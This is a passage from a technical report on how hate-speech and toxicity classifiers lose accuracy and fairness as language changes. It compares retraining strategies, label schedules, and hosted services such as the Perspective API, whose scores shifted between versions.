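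| Trained once, corrected once | 0.749 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Retrained and corrected monthly | 0.776 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| The same, with forecast proportions | 0.775 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

A single correction at launch helped, but much less than repeating it every month. As the uncorrected classifier aged, its flagging gap moved up and down between about 5 and 18 points, and tended to be smaller and steadier in the later months. The data therefore support the claim that a fairness test at launch soon goes out of date, but not that classifiers become more and more unfair with age.

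Using the forecast lowered the flagging gap further but widened the true-positive gap from 4.4 points to 5.4. This is partly because Almuzaini and colleagues chose the α that gave the smallest flagging gap, apparently in the same months that they report. With equal weight on the current and forecast proportions, the three gaps would have been 3.4, 4.1 and 3.2 points, all smaller than with monthly retraining alone. That setting would be a better choice for an operator who cares about missed abuse.

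The one-point difference in the true-positive gap may also be noise. If the comments cover about 24 months, there are about 2,500 per month. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that 15% of the comments that mention men in the whole collection are toxic. At that rate, an average month would have fewer than 200 toxic comments per group. Even a classifier with no real gap would then show an average gap of 3 or 4 points, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. The untreated classifier's gaps of 10 and 12 points are well above that level.

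The reason monthly retraining worked is less clear. The retrained classifiers learned from newer comments, but also from more of them every month, while the others had only the first batch. Almuzaini and colleagues did not test monthly retraining without the bias correction, so the improvement could come from fresh weights, recent text or a larger training set. They tested only one attribute, gender, and used logistic regression on word vectors, a much weaker model than a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The gaps between groups might behave differently with RoBERTa.

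The two other datasets give less reason to use forecasts. For requests to fund school projects, eight of the ten mixtures that gave the forecast some weight had larger flagging gaps than monthly retraining alone. The same was true for predicted incomes. The school data also show why it is useful to report the largest monthly gap alongside the average. The average flagging gap was 15.3 points with a single correction and 7.1 with monthly retraining, but the largest gap in any month was 26.1 points with a single correction and 34.9 with monthly retraining.

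### Gender and reviews in four languages

Liu, Han and Huang (2025), in *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts*, used a much stronger model, the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, on a different task. The model predicted the ratings of reviews on Trustpilot, a website where customers rate companies. The reviews are in English, French, German and Danish, and the groups are the men and women who wrote them, identified by the gender they had stated.

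The researchers divided the data for each language into four periods, covering 2007 to 2014 for Danish and 2011 to 2014 for the others. They cut the periods to equal size, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all four. They then compared each score with that of a classifier trained on the test period itself. In English, French and Danish, classifiers trained on the first period and tested on the last scored more than 3 points lower than those trained on the last. The gap was usually smaller between neighbouring periods.

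The proposed remedy, a mixture of temporal experts, needs no labels from the new period. The program turns each older review into a list of numbers and sorts the reviews into as many clusters as there are training periods. Each cluster gets its own small network, called an expert. For each new review, a router chooses the most suitable experts. Each chosen expert also receives the difference between the review and the centre of its cluster, which indicates how far the language has moved. The prediction is a weighted average of the experts' answers. The name "temporal experts" is a little misleading, because the clusters are based on content and need not match the periods.

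Liu and colleagues measure fairness by adding up how far each gender's false positive rate is from the overall rate, doing the same for the false negative rate (the share of cases missed), and adding the two sums. A lower total means the error rates are more equal between genders.

| Language | F1, ordinary model | F1, mixture | Fairness score, ordinary model | Fairness score, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
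| English | 48.9 | 53.3 | 2.21 | 2.17 |
| French | 35.1 | 45.0 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| German | 34.0 | 46.7 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| Danish | 49.8 | 52.8 | 2.13 | 2.06 |

F1 rises by 3 to 13 points, while the fairness score barely changes. Liu and colleagues describe the Danish result as a 3.28% improvement, but that is a relative figure for a fall of 0.07 in the score. They report no error margins, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

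A score of 2 is hard to interpret. With two groups, each sum equals the gap between men and women, so if the figures are percentages, the false-positive and true-positive gaps together come to about 2 points. That would be a small difference, leaving little room for improvement. The score also seems insensitive, since it stays between 1.80 and 2.23 across all five methods and four languages, while F1 ranges from 16 to 53. The classifier with an F1 of 16 has the lowest score, which should mean it is the fairest. But a classifier that gives nearly everyone the same rating will have similar error rates for men and women even though its predictions are useless.

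Liu and colleagues conclude that time can significantly affect gender fairness, but their experiments don't test this. They calculated the fairness score only for the most recent reviews. Calculating it for every cell in the grid of periods would have shown whether the gap grows with the age of the training data. They also tested the method on European legal documents in 23 languages, where it raised F1 by 7 to 21 points over the best rival method, but those documents have no information about gender.

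### Pretraining or fine-tuning data?

If a gap widens, the operator has to decide whether to replace the language model or the labelled posts. Elsafoury and colleagues compared these two sources of unfairness on the Civil Comments data, though without looking at dates. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative, and measured each model's gaps for gender, race and religion.

Their technique for removing group information from the language models before fine-tuning reduced both error gaps in only one of the nine. They also swapped identity words in the fine-tuning comments, so that a comment about Muslims also appeared as one about Christians and one about Jews. This reduced both gaps in seven of the nine. The table shows RoBERTa's results for religion, with the gaps in percentage points.

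| What they changed | AUC | False-positive gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.851 | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| Removed religious information before fine-tuning | 0.843 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Added artificial toxic comments to equalise the groups' toxic shares | 0.842 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Swapped identity words in the fine-tuning comments | 0.873 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Removed religious information after fine-tuning | 0.523 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

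The last row has perfect gaps because the classifier is almost guessing, which is one more reason to publish a measure of accuracy alongside the gap. Swapping words looks far better, but for race it raised RoBERTa's false-positive gap from 0.3 to 1.8 points and its true-positive gap from 1.1 to 3.8.

The test also favours word swapping, because Elsafoury and colleagues used the same technique to build the balanced test comments. A classifier trained on swapped sentences might do less well on real comments, where people write about Muslims and Christians in different ways. The researchers also report correlations as high as 0.99 between imbalances in the fine-tuning data and the error gaps, but each is calculated from only three data points, and they acknowledge that none is statistically significant.

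Judging by the comparison, the labelled posts are still the first thing to fix, though Feng and colleagues' partisan models show that pretraining text matters too. The method used to clean the language models may have been too weak to reveal the effect of better pretraining text.

### How few studies there are

Almuzaini and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only published one that tracks error gaps in toxicity detection from month to month. Other studies are related but don't measure this. Bokaei and colleagues analysed their Persian tweets by year and, separately, by target group. *HateDebias* (2024) proposes a classifier that keeps learning as the biases in hate-speech data vary, and *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) deals with target groups that are missing from the training data. The shortage extends beyond text. *Is It Still Fair?*, which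 compares fairness methods under drift, also notes how little attention the subject has received.

One reason is that a study needs posts with dates, toxicity labels and information about groups, and most fairness datasets have no dates. Civil Comments has all three, so researchers often use it, but it contains nothing written after 2017. The forum's operator can avoid this problem by having annotators record which group a post is about when they label it.

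Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied medical models over a much longer period in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They trained the models on operations at American veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them every quarter until 2023 on more than 1.5 million operations. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. The gap between Black and White patients widened only for pneumonia, where accuracy fell faster for Black patients.

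They also tested versions that a program recalibrated whenever the predicted risks no longer matched the outcomes for all patients combined. For readmission, this brought the gap between women and men back to about its original size. For deaths, it prevented only part of the widening, and for pneumonia it made no clear difference. About 91% of the patients were men, so the program, which checked only overall performance, was mostly responding to men's results.

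Hospital records are very different from posts, so these figures are not evidence of how fast a hate-speech filter's gaps change. But one result shows that a gap can narrow because a model gets worse for one group. The pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed this gap between the sexes. Recalibration then helped men more than women, and in later years the updated model had a larger gap than the model that was not updated.

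## Updating the model: newer text, newer labels and when to retrain

Retraining can widen or narrow a gap between groups, so the operator has to repeat the count for each group after every update. The operator can train the language model further on newer unlabelled posts, fine-tune it on newly labelled ones, or use a method that needs no new labels. Using new labels has the strongest evidence behind it but usually costs the most.

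### What each update involves

To continue the pretraining, the operator collects recent posts, removes duplicates and posts by bots, and repeats the hidden-word training on the rest. The operator then has to redo the fine-tuning, because the filter's top layer fits only the old version of the model. At the speed of Loureiro and colleagues' training, pretraining on 4.2 million tweets from one quarter would take about 17 hours on eight graphics processors.

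Retraining on new labels takes about an hour of computing, but collecting the labels takes weeks. If three annotators read each of 4,000 posts and spend a minute on each, the annotation takes 200 hours of work in total. Fine-tuning a newer language model on the old labels is quicker because it needs no new annotation, but it's only possible if someone has released a suitable model.

### Reddit comments, month by month

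If newer unlabelled text could replace newer labels, it would save most of those 200 hours. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, tested this on Reddit comments from March 2017 to February 2020. For each of the 36 months, they took a million unlabelled comments from two news forums and 25,000 comments from five political forums, including ones for Donald Trump's supporters, libertarians and the far left. The classifier had to predict which of the five forums a comment came from, so nobody had to label comments by hand. Random guessing would give a macro F1 of 20.

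Two versions of BERT were each pretrained further on a million Reddit news comments. The first version's comments were drawn evenly from all 36 months, which adapts it to Reddit but not to any particular date. The second version's comments all came from a single month. Because the amount of text is the same, any difference between the two versions has to come from the dates.

Training on Reddit comments of any date improved word prediction, cutting pseudo-perplexity on the political comments from 19.5 to 8.4. Training on comments from the same month as the test comments improved it by another 1% on average. Mismatched months had a larger, harmful effect. For example, the model adapted to April 2017 was 5.7% worse than the all-months model on comments from December 2019.

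They then fine-tuned each version on labelled comments, either from all months or from the test month. The table shows the average macro F1.

| Extra pretraining | 2,000 labels, all months | 2,000 labels, test month | 20,000 labels, all months | 20,000 labels, test month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 37.6 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Comments from all months | 39.1 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| Comments from the test month | 39.0 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 46.1 |

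The last two rows are practically the same. Training on Reddit comments added about 3 points for a classifier with few labels and less than 1 point for one with many, but the date of the comments made no difference. The date of the labels made a difference of 1 to 2 points in every row.

To find out why better word prediction didn't help classification, Röttger and Pierrehumbert looked at which hidden tokens the month-adapted models predicted better. Names made up 5% of the tokens but accounted for 37% of the improvement, mostly because of names in the news, such as the last token of "Kavanaugh" in autumn 2018 or "2019-nCov" in February 2020. People in every political forum were talking about Brett Kavanaugh, so recognising his name didn't help to tell the forums apart. Of the 4,120 word pieces whose prediction improved most, two thirds appeared in more than one forum in the same month. The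 rest appeared in an average of 1.3 comments out of 5,000, too rarely to matter.

The forums differed in how their commenters talked about the same event. When Trump dismissed his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, one commenter on the general politics forum sympathised and one on the Trump forum insulted him. Comments from news forums are poor training data for learning that difference. Unlabelled comments from the political forums might have worked better, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

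Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect newer text to help more when an event concerns only one class, or when the time span is decades instead of months. The Larkfield hostel could be an example of the first case. A language model trained on a year of forum posts would associate Larkfield with housing refugees, and the filter might then recognise an attack on "the Larkfield lot". Nobody seems to have tested this on hate speech with a suitable event.

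### How much newer text recovers

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, asked the same question about eight tasks, using tweets, news, scientific papers and restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on one period at a time and summarised the decay in a single number. If S(s, t) is the score of a model trained on period s and tested on period t, they calculate

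D(s, t) = −[S(s, t) − S(t, t)] × sign(s − t),

where the sign is −1 if the training posts are older than the test posts and +1 if they are newer. They fit a straight line through D for all the training periods, take its slope, and average the slopes over the test periods.

The sign is needed because scores usually fall whether the training posts are older or newer than the test posts. Suppose filters trained on posts from 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 score 75, 78, 80, 78 and 75 on posts from 2022. A straight line fitted to those scores would be flat, wrongly suggesting no decay. D turns the scores into −5, −2, 0, 2 and 5, which gives a slope of 2.4 points a year. However, this slope combines losses on posts newer than the training data with losses on older posts, and an operator faces only the first kind.

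The decay ranged from 0.26 points a year for predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews to 7.72 for predicting whether a Republican or a Democratic politician wrote a tweet. Luu and colleagues then continued GPT-2's pretraining on either the oldest or the newest unlabelled text and repeated the fine-tuning. The table shows F1 on the newest test period for two of the tasks.

| Task | Old labels | Old labels, extra pretraining on old text | Old labels, extra pretraining on new text | New labels, no extra pretraining |
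|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's party (tested on 2020) | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Type of scientific term (tested on 2010–2016) | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 |

On the party task, new text recovered 2.4 of the 29.6 points that new labels would have recovered. New text did much better on the scientific task, but text from before 2000 did nearly as well there, so the gain evidently came mostly from training on scientific papers rather than from their recency.

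Part of the loss on the party task is due to label shift. Republicans wrote more than twice as many of the tweets as Democrats in 2015, and by 2020 it was the other way round. Hidden-word training gives a classifier no information about each party's share of the tweets. Saerens and colleagues' correction might have recovered some of the loss without new labels or new text. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate label shift from the other causes of the loss.

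Restaurant reviews were an exception. With old labels, extra pretraining on 2014 text raised F1 on 2019 reviews from 58.3 to 60.1, and extra pretraining on 2019 text raised it to 62.3. Using the newer text therefore added about 2 points, even though performance decayed least on this task.

### Adding and subtracting models

One later study reports a clearer benefit from newer text on the same party task. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, worked directly on the models' parameters. They took the language model T5 and made three modified copies. One learned the task from the 2015 labels, and the other two learned to predict the words of unlabelled tweets, from 2015 and from 2020. They then calculated a filter for 2020 from

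new filter = base + α₁ (2015 filter − base) + α₂ (2020 text model − base) − α₃ (2015 text model − base),

separately for every parameter. If a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in the 2015 filter, 0.65 in the 2020 text model and 0.55 in the 2015 one, then α₁ = 1 and α₂ = α₃ = 0.5 give 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.75. The idea is that the difference between the two text models captures how the language changed, and that adding it brings the old filter up to date. Once the copies exist, this takes no further training.

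The largest T5 model, with 3 billion parameters, improved on later years, and it improved more on years further from 2015. A medium-sized T5 got worse on 2016 and 2017 but better on 2019 and 2020. The small T5, with 60 million parameters, did not improve, so a filter the size of BERT may not improve either.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because Nylund and colleagues tried 324 combinations of values for α₁, α₂ and α₃ and reported the best one for each year. An operator would need labelled posts from the new year to find that combination, and could use them to fine-tune the model instead. They were also surprised to find that changing only α₁ often helped. Changing α₁ uses no new text, so newer language can't fully explain the improvement.

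The arithmetic works better for filling a gap between two labelled years. For 2016 to 2019, the large model averaged 68.9 when trained on 2015 labels and 69.7 when trained on 2020 labels. Averaging the parameters of those two filters raised the score to 77.7, compared with 83.4 for filters trained on each year's own labels. This could help someone studying an archive, but not a moderation filter, which has to classify posts written after its last labels.

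These results conflict less than they seem to. In Longpre and colleagues' much larger experiment, old pretraining text lowered performance by less than half a point a year. An effect that small can easily go undetected in a three-year study of Reddit or show up as 2 points over five years of tweets or reviews. Ushio and Camacho-Collados also found that models pretrained on tweets from the test period still needed labels from that period. Continued pretraining on the forum's own posts is therefore worth doing once, especially if labels are scarce, but repeating it every quarter just to keep the model current would be hard to justify.

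### Newer labels or a better model?

Replacing the language model with a newer release usually brings improvements besides more recent training text. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) gives figures for comparing the effect of a newer model with that of newer labels. The table shows F1 on the last period of each dataset. "Old" labels come from the dataset's first period and "new" labels from the period just before the test.

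| Task and test period | BERT, old labels | BERT, new labels | RoBERTa, old labels | RoBERTa, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2019 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Negative product reviews, 2016–2018 | 65.9 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Section of a newspaper article, 2002–2004 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

Switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped more than new labels did for recognizing names in tweets. For predicting newspaper sections, new labels added 12 points and the better model only 4. RoBERTa was trained on far more text than BERT, so its advantage shouldn't be attributed to recency. But an operator who pays for new labels every year while still using a language model from 2018 may be missing a cheaper improvement.

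Agarwal and Nenkova also distinguish whether a model gets worse from whether retraining would make it better. A RoBERTa classifier trained on reviews from 2001 to 2003 scored 69.9 on reviews from the next three years and 73.9 on those from the last three, so it seemed to improve with age. A classifier with fresh labels scored 78.9 on the same reviews from the last three years. An operator who tracked only the old classifier's score would have seen no reason to retrain, even though retraining would have raised the score by 5 points.

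### Making do with the old labels

Self-labelling is the simplest method that needs no new human labels. The old filter labels a batch of new posts, and the operator trains a new filter on those labels as if people had provided them. This can work because the old filter can often label a new post correctly from wording it learned in older posts. For example, if it labels a post about Larkfield as hateful because the post contains "should be driven out of town", the new filter can learn to associate other phrases in such posts with hate.

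Agarwal and Nenkova found that self-labelling consistently improved results on all their tasks. For finding names in tweets, it even beat new human labels, perhaps partly because people had labelled only 2,000 tweets a year for that task. *Keeping in Time* (2023) reports that self-labelling also did better than continued pretraining in Agarwal and Nenkova's experiments, but it mentions a study by Ushio and others in which self-labelling was less effective at finding names than training models for specific periods.

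Trying this with a hate-speech filter is riskier. Agarwal and Nenkova deliberately chose tasks whose correct answers don't change over time, but a forum's rules can change. If the forum adds age to its hate-speech rules, the old filter will still label insults to pensioners as harmless, and a new filter trained on those labels will learn to do the same. The new filter will also learn the old one's false alarms. The complaints about parking that mention Dunmore would enter the new training set labelled as hate, and so would harmless posts about any group that the old filter treats unfairly.

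Test-time adaptation retrains the classifier on the batch of texts it has to classify. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, used it to tell machine-written text from human text. People's writing changes over time, and nobody can be sure which recent texts people wrote. Their method therefore needs labelled examples of only one class, here machine-written text, which anyone can generate in any quantity. The program trains a classifier to separate these examples from the unlabelled batch and estimates what share of the batch is machine-written. It then sets aside that share, choosing the texts that score as most likely to be machine-written, treats the rest as human, and repeats the cycle.

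One test compared a classifier trained once with an adapting classifier on abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 to 2020, when people wrote practically all of them. The classifier trained once, on 2010 abstracts, correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020, so the share it wrongly flagged as machine-written nearly doubled. The adapting classifier stayed at about 90%. Training took about 20 minutes on one processor. However, the adapting classifier was worse at catching machine-written text.

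The method would be harder to use on the forum, because nobody can produce new hate speech on demand and be sure that it resembles the real thing. The operator could use posts that moderators confirmed as hateful this month, but those are mostly posts that the old filter flagged or members reported. The method relies on the known examples being typical of their class, so the retrained classifier might treat hateful posts that both the filter and members missed as harmless. Shin and colleagues' steering vectors avoid retraining, but choosing their direction also requires some labels.

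### Leaving the language model frozen

Another way to reduce the work of updating is to build a classifier that ages slowly. Holzinger and Colletti compared frozen encoders with networks that learn more from the training data, including word-by-word networks. A frozen encoder is a language model whose parameters stay fixed after pretraining, while a small layer on top learns the task. On Amazon star ratings, the frozen encoders began with errors of 0.81 to 1.02, well above those of the word-by-word networks, but got worse more slowly. The error of DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, rose by only 0.04 on future reviews, compared with up to 0.13 for the word-by-word networks.

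The frozen encoders aged more slowly on reviews, but not enough to make up for their higher starting error. Adding their lowest starting error to their smallest increase shows that each must have had an average error of at least about 0.85 on later reviews, and even the fastest-ageing word-by-word network did slightly better than that. When sorting scientific papers by subject, the frozen encoders did not age more slowly, and DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on reviews, was one of the two that lost the most.

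The study also never compares a frozen RoBERTa with a fully fine-tuned one, which is the comparison an operator would care about most, because all the competing text networks took their input from a frozen RoBERTa. It shows that a simple layer on top ages more slowly than a complicated one. With RoBERTa frozen, an operator can store the 768 numbers it produces for each labelled post and retrain the top layer in seconds. That makes freezing useful for trying out new labels, but it isn't a reason to expect the finished filter to last.

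### How many old labels to keep

When new labels arrive, the operator can add them to the old ones (an accumulating window) or drop the oldest to make room (a sliding window). For a fixed number of training examples, newer ones are better, as Thomas and colleagues found for reports of software vulnerabilities. But an operator who already has the old labels can train on both old and new, so this finding doesn't show that the old ones should be dropped.

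Two of Röttger and Pierrehumbert's results allow a rough comparison between the benefits of newer labels and more labels. A classifier trained on 20,000 comments from a single month did 5.1% better in that month than one trained on 20,000 comments from all months. In the following month, when an operator would actually use it, the advantage fell to 1.1%. Doubling the mixed set to 40,000 comments raised F1 from 43.2 to 44.7, or 3.3%. At that pace of change, discarding half of one's labels because they are old would be a mistake. However, the mixed set included comments from after the test month, which somewhat inflates its results.

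Bokaei and colleagues' results on Persian tweets support the same conclusion, since training on ten years of labels together worked far better than training on any one year. A sliding window makes more sense when labels are plentiful or the subject changes very fast. The operator should correct or remove labels made under rules that no longer apply, even if the labels are recent.

Seasonal patterns are a small reason to keep at least a full year of training data. Nylund and colleagues trained a model on each month of news from 2012 to 2016 and found that it performed slightly better on the same month in other years than on different months. Elections, holidays and sports seasons recur, and Christmas posts may be unlike anything in a filter's training data if that data comes only from the spring.

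### When to retrain

The fastest decay in any of these studies was in a classifier built as a tool for other research. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) needed to predict which questions would attract many readers on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. They trained BERT on three months of questions from spring and summer 2024, with the 40% most viewed as one class and the 40% least viewed as the other, and tested it every week for a year.

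The question-popularity classifier's AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Unfamiliar words alone would push the AUC towards 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. A score below 0.5 means that the questions it rated as popular tended to be the unpopular ones, so the link between subject and popularity had partly reversed, which is close to concept shift. The published examples fit this explanation, since the widely read questions with unusual wording from May 2025 are about new AI tools such as Claude Code. A hate-speech filter shouldn't decay like this, because whether a post is a threat doesn't depend on how much interest people take in it.

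A second version, retrained every 13 weeks on all the questions so far, mostly scored between 0.65 and 0.70. Its score jumped to about 0.80 in each retraining week and then dropped back. These peaks were higher than the original classifier's starting score, perhaps because each retraining added more questions as well as newer ones, or because some questions from the test week were also in the training data. Either way, most of the benefit wore off well before the next retraining, so 13 weeks was too long an interval for this task.

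For a task that decays more steadily, the operator can work out an interval from the measured rate of loss. Let r be the loss in points per year of age, T the time between updates in years, and d the delay between collecting the newest posts and putting the retrained filter to use. The labels' age then rises from d to d + T before the next update, so

average loss = r × (d + T/2).

In the forum example, the filter lost 2.5 points a year. Suppose that labelling and checking take two months and that the operator can afford 4,000 labels a year.

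| Interval | New labels per update | Average loss | Loss just before the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 8,000 | 2.9 points | 5.4 points |
| One year | 4,000 | 1.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Three months | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| One month | 333 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |

If the operator keeps the old labels, the total number of labels is about the same in every row, so it is better to label a few hundred posts every month than several thousand once a year. Updating quarterly instead of yearly gains a point, but updating monthly instead of quarterly gains very little because the two-month delay remains. An operator who wants to do better should try to speed up the labelling.

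The cost that does rise with every update is checking. Someone has to choose a new threshold, count the errors for each group and read the posts on which the old and new filters disagree. If this takes c days of work, and the operator would give v days of work a year to have the filter one point better, the total cost per year is c/T + v × r × T/2, plus a part that does not depend on T. It is lowest at

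T = √(2c / (v × r)).

With c = 5, v = 16 and r = 2.5, the best interval is √(10/40) = 0.5 years, or six months. If the filter lost 10 points a year instead, the interval would be three months. A rough estimate of r is good enough because the interval varies only with its square root.

It is better for the operator to estimate r from several years of old posts, labelled under the current rules, because the filter's current scores are too imprecise. If 2% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 4,000 contains about 80 hateful ones, and the standard error of recall is 4.5 points, so a whole year's budget would not reveal a loss of 2.5 points. For the same reason, it is better to follow the schedule even if the monthly scores look fine.

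A schedule based on an average rate will still be too slow when something happens suddenly. The German newspaper's classifier and Florio and colleagues' Italian one each lost more than ten points within months. A loss that large is visible in a sample of a hundred hateful posts. A new name at the top of the list of frequent words can also signal a sudden change, and checking that list requires no labels. Either sign is a good reason to label a few hundred posts on the new subject immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled date.

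### What can go wrong with new posts

All this assumes that the operator can get new posts that resemble what people now write. A forum has its own posts, but outsiders depend on the platforms. Luu and colleagues collected 12 million tweets through Twitter's API, but Twitter ended its academic access in 2023, so other researchers can no longer repeat or extend such work on the same terms. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but only for research into systemic risks, which would hardly include training a newer filter for a forum.

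People may also be posting less. Fono and colleagues cite a 25% drop in posts on Stack Overflow within months of ChatGPT's release, and later research that found the remaining questions were harder. The easy questions went to chatbots. A classifier trained on the remaining posts will learn from a different mix of people and subjects, even if nobody writes differently.

Some of the new posts will be machine-written. A filter has to classify machine-written abuse as well, so the labelled set should contain it in proportion. In text for continued pretraining, large numbers of near-identical posts from one program can crowd out human writing. Detectors used to remove such posts also become outdated. Ren and colleagues report that when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the commercial detector Pangram recognised only 34% of the model's scientific abstracts as wholly or partly machine-written, and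 did much better after an update in May.

Mistaking human text for machine text would be worse for this purpose than missing machine text. A widely used method for estimating the share of machine-written text, trained on abstracts from 2010, put it at 15.1% of sentences in 2020, when the true figure was close to zero, because it misclassified newer human writing. An operator who cleaned the training data with such a tool would delete the changes in language that the update was meant to capture.

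Earlier moderation also leaves gaps in the data, and these are harder to notice. Posts that the filter blocked in 2023 are often missing from the archive in 2024, so the hateful posts that remain are the ones it missed. A new filter trained on the archive would have few plain insults and many borderline cases to learn from. Whole communities can disappear too. In June 2020, Reddit closed two of the five political forums that Röttger and Pierrehumbert studied, for promoting hate and violence, so nobody could collect newer comments from them. The forum's operator should keep removed posts in a protected store, with their labels and dates, as far as privacy law allows. Selecting posts for labelling before the filter acts on them also helps.

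A model updated only on new posts gets worse at classifying old ones. Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned a small T5 on the party task one month after another. Its score on each year's tweets peaked when training reached the end of that year, then declined as training continued. For a filter, getting worse at recognizing 2018 slang does little harm until people start using that slang again. Training on old and new labeled posts shuffled together mostly prevents the problem. Testing each update on a fixed set of a few hundred older hateful posts will show whether the filter has become worse at detecting them.

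## Using a hosted classifier or a prompted large language model instead

A forum operator who does not want to label new posts every few months can leave the updating to someone else. One option is a hosted classifier, which runs on its provider's computers. The forum sends it each post and gets back a score, and the provider decides when to retrain it. The other option is a large language model. The forum puts its written rules in the model's instructions (the prompt), sends them with each post, and gets back an answer on whether the post breaks them.

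| | Small fine-tuned filter | Hosted classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| To apply a new rule | Correct the labels and retrain | Wait for the provider, whose definitions apply | Edit the prompt |
| To learn new slang | Add newer labelled posts | Wait for the provider to retrain | Switch to a newer model, or add search results to the prompt |
| Can the version stay fixed? | Yes | Only if the provider allows it | Yes, if the operator runs a downloaded copy |

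With its own filter, the forum can check which words go with which label in the training data and when people wrote the posts. It can't do that with either of these options, because the training data belongs to another company. The provider of a hosted service may also change the model without announcing it.

### The Perspective API

The best-known hosted classifier is Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017. It was free, covered 18 languages, and gave each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and states that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service.

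*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 compared other systems with Perspective, and 140 used it as the measuring instrument: 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter pretraining text, and 61 to grade the output of language models. Any change in Perspective therefore also changed what those 140 papers measured. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes, and users could not go back to an earlier version.

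*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences that researchers had scored with Perspective by September 2020, with 25,000 picked from each quarter of the score range. In February 2023, only 5,228 sentences were still in the top quarter and 48,600 were in the bottom one. Among the sentence beginnings used as prompts, the number scoring above 0.5 fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, though the paper's text gives the fall as 49%.

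Many of the new scores were better. A sentence about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang went from 0.87 to 0.01, and several sentences with swear words inside longer words went from below 0.3 to above 0.6. But the sentences had not changed, so a forum that compared its average score in 2020 with its average in 2023 could have mistaken a change in the classifier for its members becoming more polite.

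The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score the toxicity of texts generated by 37 models. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same texts again in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. One of OpenAI's older models rose from 35th place to 23rd. The most recently added models kept their scores, so the old ranking partly reflected which version of Perspective had scored each model.

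Mixing old and new scores causes another error. Studies usually report results separately for toxic and harmless prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring only the models' texts, while keeping the old labels for the prompts, made the models look less toxic than rescoring both. This is probably because the "toxic" group still contained thousands of harmless prompts like the one about the football club.

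### Gaps that outsiders can measure but not explain

Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective flagged African-American English, reclaimed slurs and posts about LGBTQ+ people too often, and missed much of the hate against marginalised groups. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) describes a test on machine-written texts about gay people, in which Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". Dixon and colleagues had described the same kind of mistake years earlier.

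The forum could look for the cause in its own filter by counting how often *gay* occurs in posts with each label. Perspective's users could not do this, because Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were or exactly what instructions they followed. Hartmann and colleagues therefore call such disparities "measurable but not explicable". They add that Jigsaw published more about its failures than its competitors did, so Perspective's long list of known problems does not mean other services are better.

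The scores are also hard to interpret. Jigsaw normalised them on a data set in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% probability of toxicity on that data set, Saerens and colleagues' correction would lower it to about 5% on a forum where 2% of posts are toxic.

### Noticing when a hosted model changes

Hartmann and colleagues and Pozzobon and colleagues both recommend recording the date of every score. An operator should also store the text, the threshold and the version number if there is one. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend scoring a fixed control set again whenever a benchmark adds a model. For a forum, once a month would be a sensible interval. Suppose the service flagged 12% of the forum's control posts and 6% of its new posts in March. The figures for April could then point to different causes:

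| Control posts flagged in April | New posts flagged in April | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9% | The new posts changed |
| 8% | 4% | The service changed |
| 8% | 6% | Both changed |

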